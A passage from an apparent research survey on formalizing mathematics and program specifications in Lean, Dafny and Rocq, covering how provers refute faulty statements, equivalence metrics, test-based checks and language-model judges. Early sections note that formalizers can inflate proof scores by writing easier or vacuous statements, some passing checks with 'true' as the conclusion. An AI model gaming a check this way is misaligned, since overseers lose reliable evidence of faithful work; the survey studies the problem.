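According to the paper's text, the better formalizer adds 11.2 points and the better prover adds 6.4. The first figure should be 10.8, because it assumes a final score of 18.4% and the results give 18.0%. Both gains are measured against the weakest alternative, which is Herald among the formalizers and Goedel-Prover among the provers. Against the strongest alternatives, both gains are smaller, but the formalizer still matters more, adding 6.3 points to the prover's 1.2.

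These scores count proofs, so a formalizer can raise them by writing easier statements. With all four provers, the fully trained Mathesis formalizer outscored the human experts, which is hard to explain by faithfulness alone. Yu and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that the experts spelled out every premise, such as the domain of each function, in a style that was rare in the provers' training data. The second is that some unfaithful translations may have passed the automatic check. In a separate test, about 94% of the translations the check approved were faithful. A few translations passed with "true" as their whole conclusion, and Yu and colleagues excluded these from the results. The second training stage may add to the problem because it rewards provability directly.

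The fully trained Mathesis formalizer had a higher acceptance rate than the Kimina formalizer mostly because more of its Lean statements compiled. With one attempt per problem, 50% of the Kimina formalizer's statements compiled and 21% also passed the check of meaning, so 42% of the compiling statements were judged faithful. For the Mathesis formalizer, 93% compiled and 50% also passed the check of meaning, so 54% of the compiling statements were judged faithful. If that share had stayed at 42%, the acceptance rate would still have risen from 21% to 39%, which accounts for about 18 of the 29 points gained.

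DeepSeek-V3, a general model with no special training as a formalizer, produced statements that compiled 54% of the time, about as often as those from Kimina's formalizer. Of all its statements, 36% both compiled and were judged faithful. That is 67% of those that compiled, a higher share than for either specialist. DeepSeek-V3 also seems to have been the judge, which may have favoured its own translations. Claude 3.5 would not have had that advantage, and 73% of its compiled statements were judged faithful. However, fewer of its statements compiled, and those may have been for easier problems. The ability to translate a text faithfully into Lean seems to depend a good deal on general training, even in models that are worse at Lean itself.

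### By-product or separate training?

In AlphaProof, Goedel-Prover and Mathesis, one model learns to translate and another learns to prove. The formalizer improves because its developers train it directly, by showing it translations or rewarding it for good ones. StepFun-Formalizer and FormaRL were also trained this way. None of these pipelines tests whether a model that practises proving also gets better at translating. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), a later system built around Goedel-Prover-V2, also uses separate models to formalize the problem, check the meaning and attempt the proof.

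So the skill comes from the money spent on building provers, rather than from learning to prove. That still counts against the strongest form of the differential-acceleration worry, which assumes that specification skill needs its own funding, because developers who wanted better provers paid for formalizers. Some also released them publicly. Proving also helps clean up the data, since a disproof can expose a faulty statement.

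However, this money buys a narrow capability. The formalizers translate short, self-contained mathematics problems, and their developers can accept many unfaithful translations as long as the prover keeps improving. Demand for translation could also disappear, because self-play produces new statements without it.

Products that take questions in ordinary language create a stronger incentive to translate them faithfully. Yu and colleagues built their system into Huawei's assistant, Celia, to help with examination problems. On 95 proof questions, DeepSeek-R1 reached 65.3% accuracy with informal reasoning. Their system reached 69.4%, and 84.2% when they added an exchange between formal and informal reasoning. A student who asks for a proof gains nothing from a proof of a different problem, so an unfaithful translation hurts the developer even when the prover succeeds.

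## How a stronger prover exposes faulty specifications

A model can deliver better specifications without getting better at writing them if a prover rejects some of its bad drafts. Suppose that of 100 drafts, 60 are faithful, 20 are false, and 20 are true but weaker than the source text. If the prover refutes half of the false drafts, 60 of the remaining 90 are faithful, or 67%. If it refutes all of them, the share rises to 60 of 80, or 75%. A stronger prover can't raise it further, because the 20 weak drafts are true and so can't be refuted.

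This filter is less strict than keeping only the statements a prover can prove. It rejects a draft only when Lean has checked an argument against it, and the model can use that argument to repair the draft.

### Refuting a statement

To refute a formal statement, a prover proves its negation. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) gives the example of a statement that every natural number equal to 4 is prime. A program rewrites this as the claim that not every such number is prime, and the prover tries to prove that claim.

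*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake that a prover could catch this way. An agent built on GPT-5.2 had to translate into Lean the claim that a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The usual argument takes any matrix *A* in *G*. Its inverse is also in *G*, so their product, the identity, is too.

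In the agent's version, the assumptions were that *G* contains *AB* whenever it contains *A* and *B*, and *A*⁻¹ whenever it contains *A*. There was no assumption that the matrices in *G* are invertible. In ordinary mathematics, "closed under inverses" implies that the inverses exist. But Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines the inverse of a singular matrix, which has no true inverse, as the zero matrix.

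Let *G* contain only the zero matrix. It is nonempty, the product of zero with itself is zero, and in Lean the inverse of zero is also zero, so *G* meets every assumption. But *G* does not contain the identity (for *n* ≥ 1), so the statement is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded the translation 10 out of 10 for faithfulness and GPT-5.2 had given it 6, while three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A prover that finds this set can disprove the statement by verifying a few short facts.

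The counterexample shows that an assumption is missing, but not which one. Requiring every matrix in *G* to be invertible gives the intended theorem. Adding the identity to the assumptions would also exclude the counterexample, but it would make the theorem circular. A model that revises its drafts until they are provable could end up with either version.

A refutation can also mean that the source is wrong and the translation is faithful. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports a claim about power series that fails for the exponential function, although its Lean version matched the text.

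Failing to prove a statement is much weaker evidence against it than refuting it. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three faulty statements that survived several rounds of the AI agent's own review. The agent kept leaving their proofs unfinished and proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The prover's instructions in *h1* (2026) warn against the opposite mistake and allow a disproof only when the model has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation. A better prover therefore exposes false statements only if it also looks for disproofs. The textbook-translation pipeline in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tries to prove the negation when several proving agents report that a statement is false.

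### Aristotle on VERINA

Refutation works for programs too, but the result is harder to interpret. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 3 December 2025) reports how Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, performed on a benchmark of verified programs. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, each of the 189 items contains a precondition, a program, a postcondition and a goal, which states that the program's output meets the postcondition on every input that meets the precondition. Aristotle proved 160 of the goals (84.7%) and refuted 23, and the 96.8% in the title counts both.

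A refutation here means that the program's output violates the postcondition on some valid input. Either the program or the specification must be wrong, but the refutation does not show which. In one item, the program returns the *k* most frequent integers in a list, and the postcondition requires integers that occur equally often to appear in order of first occurrence. Aristotle's counterexample is the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with *k* = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, so the postcondition requires 4 to come before 1, but the program's output does not comply. Harmonic describes this in one place as a bug in the algorithm and in another as an incorrectly stated postcondition. Which description is right depends on how the user wanted ties handled.

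Aristotle's proof of this counterexample runs compiled code instead of relying on Lean's kernel alone. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise against the command the proof uses, because it requires trusting the whole compiler. A person can still check this result by hand, because it involves a list of five numbers.

The 160 proofs are weaker evidence that the specifications are correct than their number suggests. *VerusEval* (2026) explains that verifying a correct program shows only that the specification allows that program's behaviour, and the specification might still accept wrong outputs. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys et al., 2026) also questions how much the 96.8% shows about Aristotle's ability, because many VERINA specifications contain a formula that computes the answer. A program can copy that formula, which makes the proof nearly automatic. This objection applies more to the proofs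 than to the counterexamples.

### Proving that no program can comply

WybeCoder is a system in which language-model agents write a program and its proof together. On VERINA, the agents receive a specification but no fixed program, so they cannot refute the pair as Aristotle did. Instead, Gloeckle and colleagues let an agent prove that the specification is unsatisfiable. If *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition, the agent has to prove

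∃*x* such that *P*(*x*) and, for every *y*, not *Q*(*x*, *y*).

A specification is unsatisfiable if some valid input has no acceptable output. Nobody tells the agent whether the specification is satisfiable, so it has to decide whether to write a program or try to prove that such an input exists.

Most of the models tested proved 12 specifications unsatisfiable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 11. GPT-5 succeeded in 347 of 384 attempts on these cases. Such a proof shows that the specification is at fault, because no program could satisfy it. Gloeckle and colleagues point out that this is a stronger result than Harmonic's.

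If both runs used the same specifications, their results can be compared. No program can meet an unsatisfiable specification, so the 12 that WybeCoder showed to be unsatisfiable should all be among the items that Aristotle refuted or left unsettled. At least 11 of Aristotle's 23 refutations would then concern other specifications. In those cases, the program may be wrong, or the specification may accept some output but not the right one.

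### When assumptions contradict each other

A statement with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. Verification researchers call this vacuity, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces methods for detecting it back to 2001. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in a combinatorics benchmark. Someone had tried to specify that *N* is the smallest period of a repeating sequence by assuming that no smaller number is a period. But under the formal definition, Lean could easily prove that a smaller number was a period, so the assumptions could never hold.

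A prover can look for such cases by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If a proof of the statement already exists, Mei and Douglas have a method that takes less work. They replace the conclusion with a placeholder for which Lean has no definition or facts, then check the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, usually because the assumptions are contradictory.

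This method caught a mistake that every other method in the comparison missed, including several language-model judges. The source listed the complex zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed they were in order of increasing real part. Some of these zeros have real parts as close to 0 as one likes, so no zero can come first in that order, and the Lean version's assumptions contradict each other.

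The vacuity check also raises false alarms. It flagged 39 statements across three outside datasets, and expert reviewers classed 21 of those flags as false alarms. Two of the datasets had no finished proofs, so Mei and Douglas could only test whether simple proof commands closed the goal. A stronger prover would supply more finished proofs and let them run the full check more often.

Provers can also rule out vacuity by constructing an example that meets all the assumptions. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) formalizes a research result in geometry and identifies vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out. It gives high priority to constructing certain known spaces in Lean, which would show that objects satisfying its definitions exist, and ranks this above proving more of the published results it still assumes without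 proof.

### Trivial programs and equivalent statements

A specification can be satisfiable and still require almost nothing. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives an example for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. The specification constrains only the length of the result, so a program that returns the right number of zeros satisfies it. If a prover can verify such a program, the specification probably leaves out most of the task.

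But few bad specifications are that empty. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by models trained to write verified Dafny code. In 60, the specification was weaker than the reference, and in 51, the verifier could not complete the proof. Only four had trivial specifications, such as a postcondition that is always true.

Another check is to write two formalizations of the same text independently and have the prover try to show that each implies the other. If it refutes either implication, at least one formalization is wrong. If it proves both, the formalizations are equivalent, which is some evidence that they are faithful, though they may share a misreading. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations that two language-model judges had accepted. An automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 undecided, some of which a better prover might settle.

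A better prover can also make this check less reliable. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that any two provable statements are logically equivalent, even "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". A prover can therefore prove that each implies the other by proving each one separately. Under two of the four prompts they tested, a language model proved both implications for about two in five pairs of statements that did not mean the same thing.

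Their remedy is a program that inspects the proof and accepts it only if it turns one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. The program accepted proofs for none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, for 81% of the 407 equivalent pairs. With this check, a stronger prover can confirm more equivalent pairs without also confirming non-equivalent ones.

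### The binary search again

The four wrong specifications for binary search show where these checks stop working.

| Wrong specification | What a prover can show | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition demands a strictly increasing array | A correct program satisfies it | No |
| The precondition allows unsorted arrays | A binary search for 3 in the array 3, 2, 3 can return position 2 instead of 0 | Yes, if the program is a binary search |
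| The postcondition demands a position that holds k | No output is acceptable when k is absent | Yes |
| The postcondition accepts any position that holds k | A correct program satisfies it | No |

Unlike the statement about matrices, the specification that accepts any position of k passes every check that uses the specification alone. Its precondition is consistent because sorted arrays exist. A correct binary search satisfies the specification, so a prover can neither refute that program nor show that the specification is unsatisfiable. The specification is also not trivial, because its postcondition allows −1 only when k is absent, which rules out a program that always returns −1.

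*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a tool that comes closer. It makes small changes to a verified program, keeps the versions that still verify, and looks for an input on which they behave differently. Here, given the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it might find one program that returns the position of the first 20 and another that returns the position of the last. That would prove that the specification allows both answers. This is a fault only because the informal description says "leftmost"; if the task had asked for any position of k, allowing both would be correct.

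Detecting the fault therefore requires a second record of what was intended. This could be the test case from Agarwal and colleagues, which marks position 3 as wrong, or an independent formalization that requires the leftmost position. A prover could show that the two formalizations disagree, and someone would then have to check the text to see which was right.

The overly strict precondition can go undetected in the same way. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a tool that finds preconditions a Dafny proof does not need. If the strictness requirement were a separate clause, the tool might report that a correct program never uses it. But a program that returns any matching position does rely on strictness, so the tool would report nothing in the case where the user gets a wrong program.

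### Which errors become rarer

Better provers should reduce the number of specifications that are false, impossible to satisfy or based on contradictory assumptions. These mistakes often come from a misused library function, a forgotten special case or a missing assumption. Provers help much less with dropped requirements, weakened conclusions and needlessly narrow preconditions. In the binary search, the prover misses the two errors that can leave a user with a valid proof and a wrong program. Most of the errors a prover catches would have blocked the proof anyway, so catching them mainly saves time. Contradictory assumptions are the exception, because they allow a worthless proof to succeed.

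The errors that escape occur in practice. They include the oversimplified statements that Ospanov and colleagues found in miniF2F. *DafnyCert* cites an earlier tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

Research mathematics has an advantage here because people know roughly how hard a problem should be. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of Lean statements, many of them unsolved problems, on which AlphaProof regularly attempts proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty formalizations. Aristotle solved problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list in late 2025, but according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it proved a weaker version than Erdős intended. In Nguyễn's discussion thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first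 asked for someone to confirm the formal statement. Software lacks this safeguard against weak specifications because an easy proof about a sorting routine doesn't make people suspicious the way an easy proof of a famous open problem does.

Finding the remaining errors requires a person or model to compare the specification with its source. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audited 50 formalizations that people had already written and reviewed by hand, and found mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, the models found that the paper itself had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. A prover could in principle have refuted those seven theorems, but only a careful reader can catch a formalization that is true but too weak.

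## How specification quality is measured

No checker can determine whether a specification is faithful, so researchers estimate its faithfulness. Their choice of method affects whether specification skill appears to keep pace with proving skill. They mainly use four measures.

| Measure | Input | Procedure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile rate | The formal statement | The proof assistant checks syntax and types | Passes well-formed statements that mean the wrong thing |
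| Proved equivalence | The statement and a trusted reference | A prover tries to derive each from the other | Fails faithful statements when the prover finds no proof |
| Test cases | The specification and input–output pairs marked right or wrong | A program or prover checks which pairs the specification accepts | Misses faults that no test touches, and may fail specifications that are hard to reason about |
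| Model grading | The statement and the informal text | A language model scores how well they match | Rejects faithful statements written in an unusual way |

### Compile rate

The compile rate is exact and easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether a specification has the intended meaning. Yang and colleagues give the example of a task to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a Rocq specification that compiles but requires *i* ≤ *j* whenever the returned string occurs at position *i* and any longest string occurs at position *j*. In the list "a", "a", the string "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0, which no output can satisfy.

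A specification can also fail to compile even though the model interpreted the task correctly. Yang and colleagues examined 156 such failures by the three strongest models they tested. The model had mixed up types, such as natural numbers and integers, in 45% of them and had left out a library import in 22%.

These errors do not cancel out when researchers compare models. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports a manual evaluation of translations of undergraduate problems from 65 combinations of model and method. Compile rate had a correlation of 0.655 with human-judged accuracy and seemed more useful for comparing methods on a single model. When the models could choose among many samples, Llemma 34B, which had extra training on mathematics, had the highest compile rate, but GPT-4o had the highest accuracy.

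### Proving equivalence to a reference

If a benchmark supplies a trusted formal statement for each problem, a prover can try to derive that statement and the model's version each from the other. Liu and colleagues' metric BEq does this with Lean's search commands and a language model that writes proofs. Poiroux and colleagues' version, BEq+, leaves out the language model, so it runs on ordinary processors and is easier to reproduce.

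BEq+ counts two statements as equivalent only if it can derive each from the other. To derive statement B from statement A, it first runs a Lean command that searches for a one-step proof. It accepts a proof only if the proof uses A, so that unrelated true theorems do not count as equivalent. If the search fails, BEq+ matches A's conclusion to B's and tries to derive A's assumptions from B's. If that also fails, it tries to prove A's conclusion from A as an intermediate claim, then uses that claim to finish the proof of B.

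Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on 3,752 human-labelled translations, of which 1,142 were faithful. Of the translations BEq+ marked as equivalent, 98% were faithful, but it identified only 48.3% of all the faithful translations. The conference version of the paper, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025), presents the metric and the labelled translations as tools for measuring progress.

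An equivalence score is a lower bound, apart from the few false matches, because the benchmark counts any pair the search can't settle as a failure. Suppose a prover shows that 40 of 100 statements are equivalent to their references and can't settle the other 60. The score is 40%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

This bound can be loose. In the check by Zhang and colleagues, BEq certified 113 of 183 pairs, although nearly all of them should have been equivalent. A human expert had confirmed that one statement in each pair was faithful, and two language-model judges had accepted the other. BEq certified all 46 pairs that encoded the claim in the same way, but only about half of those that encoded it differently (67 of 137).

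A lower bound such as BEq+ can also understate progress. On a corrected version of ProofNet, Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 translations of each problem, discarded those that did not compile, and picked one of the rest with a text-similarity heuristic. Compared with a single translation, this raised human-judged accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%, but the BEq+ score rose only from 18.5% to 23.4%. With the smaller Llemma 7B, accuracy rose by 18.4 points and the BEq+ score by 11.4, so no constant factor would convert BEq+ gains into accuracy gains for both models.

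BEq+ still ranks systems well. Its scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human-judged accuracy over the 65 combinations. This result depends on good references. Before measuring it, Poiroux and colleagues corrected mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. If a reference is faulty, BEq+ fails faithful translations and can pass ones that repeat the mistake.

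### Comparing a specification with its program

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a specification without a reference specification by comparing it with a program. The model writes both in Dafny, and the verifier checks that the program satisfies the specification. The verifier must also prove that any output the specification accepts equals the program's output. The pair earns the paper's equivalence score only if both checks succeed.

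In one example, a program returns the larger of two integers *a* and *b*, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least *a*. The program passes ordinary verification. The reverse check fails because when *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the postcondition accepts 1 while the program returns 2. The same check would reject the binary-search postcondition that accepts any position of k, even if the task had allowed any position. The score therefore suits tasks with only one correct output.

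A specification can pass both checks and still be unfaithful to the user's request, because the program and the specification can be based on the same misreading. On Zeng and colleagues' new set of synthetic problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs, at 2.65%, but its programs were often simplified and did not do what the user had asked. They therefore add a step in which one model translates the specification back into ordinary language and another judges whether it matches the request.

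Low scores are also hard to interpret. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 75.81% of the problems in CloverBench, an older Dafny benchmark, with four attempts at each, but none of the new problems. To succeed, it had to write a correct program, a tight specification and the hints that Dafny needs for both proofs, and the score doesn't show which of these it got wrong. Even CloverBench's own published pairs often fail, with only 61.29% earning the equivalence score. Some failures do expose real faults. Among 50 expert-written examples from another benchmark, an earlier review had found fault with 10% of the specifications. The equivalence check led Zeng and colleagues to nine more examples with ambiguous specifications or faulty code.

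### Running the specification on test cases

Researchers can check a specification with test cases, like the four that Agarwal and colleagues gave for binary search, without proving anything about every possible input. But test cases cover only some inputs, so a specification that passes may still be wrong on others.

Some specifications are programs that a computer can run on each pair. Many Rocq specifications can't be run because they contain conditions, such as "for every position", with no procedure for checking them. Yang and colleagues' method, COINS, therefore puts the values from each test into the specification and asks a language model to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts them.

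Yang and colleagues applied COINS to the 164 short programming tasks of HumanEval. Each model received the task description and a correct Python program, and wrote a specification in Rocq. The positive tests were about 756 correct input-output pairs per task, taken from an expanded version of HumanEval. To make negative tests, Yang and colleagues introduced bugs into the Python program, for example by changing + to −, and recorded wrong outputs until they had ten for each task.

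A specification had to compile, then accept the first positive test, then accept all of them. The proving model had up to three attempts at each proof and received Rocq's error messages between attempts. For each negative test, the model first judged whether the specification accepted the wrong output, and attempted a proof only if its answer was yes. A specification was disqualified if the model proved that it accepted a wrong output.

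Yang and colleagues chose the proving model by running six models on specifications that human experts had written and reviewed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, so they used it as the prover for the results below. These results cover models available in late 2025. The last column gives the share of compiling specifications that passed every test.

| Author of the specifications | Compiled | Accepted first test | Passed every test | Share of those that compiled |
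|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 (28.05%) | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 (15.24%) | 23% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 (14.63%) | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 (4.27%) | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 (1.83%) | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 (1.22%) | 15% |
| Human experts | – | 124 | 50 (30.49%) | – |

The best model's 28.05% is close to the 30.49% that the human specifications scored (last row). Experts had reviewed every human specification, yet Gemini could prove all the positive tests for only 30.49% of them. Most of the rest are presumably correct, so the prover's strength limits the score. The limit also varies by prover, as the same human specifications scored 19.51% with Claude 4.5 Opus, 16.46% with GPT-5 and zero with DeepSeek-V3.1.

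Requiring a proof of every positive test makes the cap especially low. A prover that independently succeeded at each test 99.9% of the time would get through 756 tests less than half the time. In practice, a model that proves one test tends to prove the others too, because it adapts its first proof to the later tests. Many failures had nothing to do with the specification's meaning. The model tried to prove parts of a claim that Rocq had already proved automatically, or large test inputs exhausted the available memory.

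A weak prover makes negative tests easier to pass, because a specification passes whenever the model finds no proof that it accepts a wrong output. None of the 107 model-written specifications that passed the positive tests failed a negative one. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positive tests already ensure precision on such simple programs. It may also mean that the negative tests were too easy to pass.

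To separate skill at writing specifications from skill at proving, Yang and colleagues first had each model prove the tests for its own specifications. Replacing those specifications with human ones raised the average pass rate by 5.08 points, and replacing the prover with Gemini raised it by 3.05. The second average includes Gemini itself, whose prover did not change. For the other five models, the gains were about 5.6 and 3.7 points. A large part of the apparent difference in specification skill therefore came from proving.

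The human pass rate is not a strict upper limit for models. For each task, Yang and colleagues took a passing specification from the highest-ranked model that had one. This gave 59 passing specifications, nine more than the experts had. Both the models and the experts passed 29 tasks, only the models passed 30, and only the experts passed 21. A model can pass where an expert fails by writing a specification that is easier to prove things about. Rocq can compute recursive functions directly, and when Yang and colleagues rewrote the human specifications in a style that avoids them, the pass rate dropped substantially.

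Yang and colleagues compare how often frontier models and experts produce formal specifications, but they pool six models and count any human specification that Gemini couldn't handle as a failure. The comparison therefore doesn't establish their suggestion that the models approach the experts' rate. They also tried to prove that the two specifications for each of the 29 shared tasks were equivalent. They succeeded in both directions for nine pairs and in one direction for three. Inspection showed that those three pairs were also equivalent, while the other 17 remained unsettled. Requiring a full equivalence proof would have confirmed less than a third of the pairs, even though both specifications had passed every test.

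Gemini and GPT-5, the two strongest models on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, also wrote the best specifications, while Claude 4.5 Opus led on a software-engineering benchmark. Yang and colleagues suggest that writing specifications may be closer to mathematical reasoning than to coding. But they tested only six models, and GPT-5 beat Claude by a single specification. Gemini and GPT-5 also used extended reasoning, while Claude and DeepSeek did not. Much of the ranking also reflects knowledge of Rocq, since among specifications that compiled, GPT-4o's passed more often than GPT-5's, though GPT-4o may have compiled only the easier ones.

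### Grading by language models

A language-model judge needs no reference, tests or proof, so researchers can use it on any text. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade Lean translations of textbook mathematics from 0 to 10, and accepted a translation if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9. To test this rule, three people who had not seen the grades reviewed 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle. The rule's results matched the majority verdict on 54 of them. Results from LeanScorer, the judging method Yu and colleagues developed for Mathesis, matched it on 45.

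The judges' acceptances were more reliable than their rejections. The reviewers upheld 44 of the 46 acceptances, but only four of the seven rejections of translations that compiled. Reviewers upheld 54 of 67 rejections in a larger set produced by Zhang and colleagues' own agent. Adding a second judge changed little, since Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

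Many wrong rejections concern unusual but equivalent wording. For example, one textbook statement describes the orthogonal matrices as the invertible matrices *A* with *AA*ᵀ = *I*. GPT-6 Astra's translation equated this set with the matrices for which *A*ᵀ*A* = *I*, which is correct for square matrices. GPT-5.2 gave the translation a score of 6, partly because the product was in the other order.

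Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements, including one that omitted the assumption *a* ≤ *b* and was false without it.

### Why a fixed judge can hide progress

How much a rejection means depends on how often the system under test makes mistakes. Consider only the statements that compile, and let

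- *e* be the share of them that are unfaithful,
- *f* be the share of faithful statements that the judge wrongly rejects, and
- *m* be the share of unfaithful statements that the judge misses and accepts.

The judge correctly rejects a share *e*(1 − *m*) of all the statements and wrongly rejects a share (1 − *e*)*f*. The share of its rejections that are real errors is therefore

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

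Suppose that *f* and *m* are both 10%. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, the formula gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If 1% are unfaithful, it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8%. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second case, most of the statements it rejects are faithful. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 compiling statements.

| Unfaithful statements | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge | Real errors among the rejections |
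|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 660 | 340 | 270 (79%) |
| 100 | 820 | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| 10 | 892 | 108 | 9 (8%) |
| 1 | 899 | 101 | 1 (1%) |

Between the last two rows, the system's errors fall tenfold, but the judge's acceptance rate rises by less than one percentage point. That rate can never exceed 90%, because the judge rejects a tenth of all faithful statements. Lean's kernel imposes no such ceiling on proof scores. Even if proving and specifying improved equally fast, a chart could show proof scores approaching 100% while specification scores levelled off just below 90%. The judge's errors would create this apparent lag in specification.

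Something like this seems to have happened when GPT-5.2 graded two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 of their translations that compiled. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, review these rejections and GPT-6.1 Sol check the reviews. Only four of the 54 were classified as translation errors. For the older agent, human reviewers had upheld 53 of GPT-5.2's 64 rejections.

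The review has weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work, and the procedure missed ten of 57 errors in translations that people had already labelled. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' overall error rates are unknown. But some of the evidence does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these cases, the two translations had identical wording but received grades of 10 and 2.

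Repeating the grading with the same judge helped only a little. When GPT-5.2 graded each rejected translation five more times, it still rejected 37 of the 50 that the review had not classed as errors. Giving it the relevant library definitions did not change its majority verdict on any of the older systems' translations that people had judged faithful.

A flawed judge can still rank systems correctly. The share of compiling statements it accepts is

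*A* = *m* + (1 − *f* − *m*)(1 − *e*),

which rises as *e* falls, provided that *f* and *m* add up to less than 1. But the ranking is reliable only if *f* and *m* are the same for every system. Models that phrase statements in unusual ways may face a higher *f*.

Researchers who know *f* and *m* can solve the equation for the faithful share, 1 − *e* = (*A* − *m*) / (1 − *f* − *m*). When the acceptance rate *A* is near its ceiling, however, small uncertainties in *f* and *m* can change the conclusion. GPT-5.2 accepted about 88% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations. If *m* is 10%, about 89% of the translations are faithful when *f* is 2%, and practically all of them are when *f* is 12%.

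### What a fair comparison requires

To compare specification and proving fairly, researchers must give the same model the same problems for both tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same access to error messages. These conditions differed in COINS, where models had three attempts at each proof, with feedback, but a specification that failed to compile was rejected without a retry. Researchers also need to check the informal texts and reference statements beforehand, because errors like those in miniF2F distort both scores.

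Researchers should report what share of specifications compile and, separately, what share of those are faithful. If a prover does the scoring, they should also separate the specifications it proved correct, those it proved incorrect and those it could not settle. Scoring human-written specifications with the same prover shows how much of a low result is due to the prover.

Comparisons over time need to score old and new specifications with the same prover, because a better prover raises scores even if the specifications haven't changed. In COINS, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini as the prover nearly doubled the score of the human specifications. If researchers use a language model as the judge, people need to check a sample of the statements it accepts and rejects from each new model, because error rates measured on older models may no longer apply. Lean should settle disputes where it can.

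Even with these controls, scoring 60% on both proofs and specifications would not show equal skill, since a problem can be easy to state and hard to prove. Comparing how far each error rate falls from one model to the next on the same problems is more informative. If a new model fails half as many proofs as its predecessor but makes just as many specification errors, and the judge is accurate enough to have detected an improvement, that is evidence that specification skill is lagging behind proof skill.

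## Models compared before and after mathematics training

The most direct test of transfer would be to train a copy of a model on mathematics alone and score the specifications that both versions write. Several groups have trained such copies but scored them on coding, logic puzzles and instruction following instead of specifications. Their results show how far mathematics training carries over to other skills, and the findings have changed since 2025.

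### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning and compared each with the model it started from. They used four benchmarks for mathematics, four for other reasoning (coding, science, planning and medical questions) and four for non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

The relative gain on a benchmark is (score after − score before) / score before. If Δ is the average relative gain over a group of benchmarks, the Transferability Index for other reasoning is

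TI_other = 100 × Δ_other / Δ_math,

and TI_non is the same ratio for non-reasoning tasks. A value of 50 means that the other skills gained half as much as mathematics, in proportion to where they began. A negative value usually means that they got worse.

Huan and colleagues list transferability indices for 15 models. The index for non-reasoning tasks (TI_non) is negative for all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude in the abstract that most models fail to transfer their gains, but this fits only the non-reasoning tasks, since the index for other reasoning tasks (TI_other) is positive for 14 of the 15 models.

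Because these models differ in size, data and starting point, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other by reinforcement learning on the final answers.

| Test (scores in %) | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
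|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
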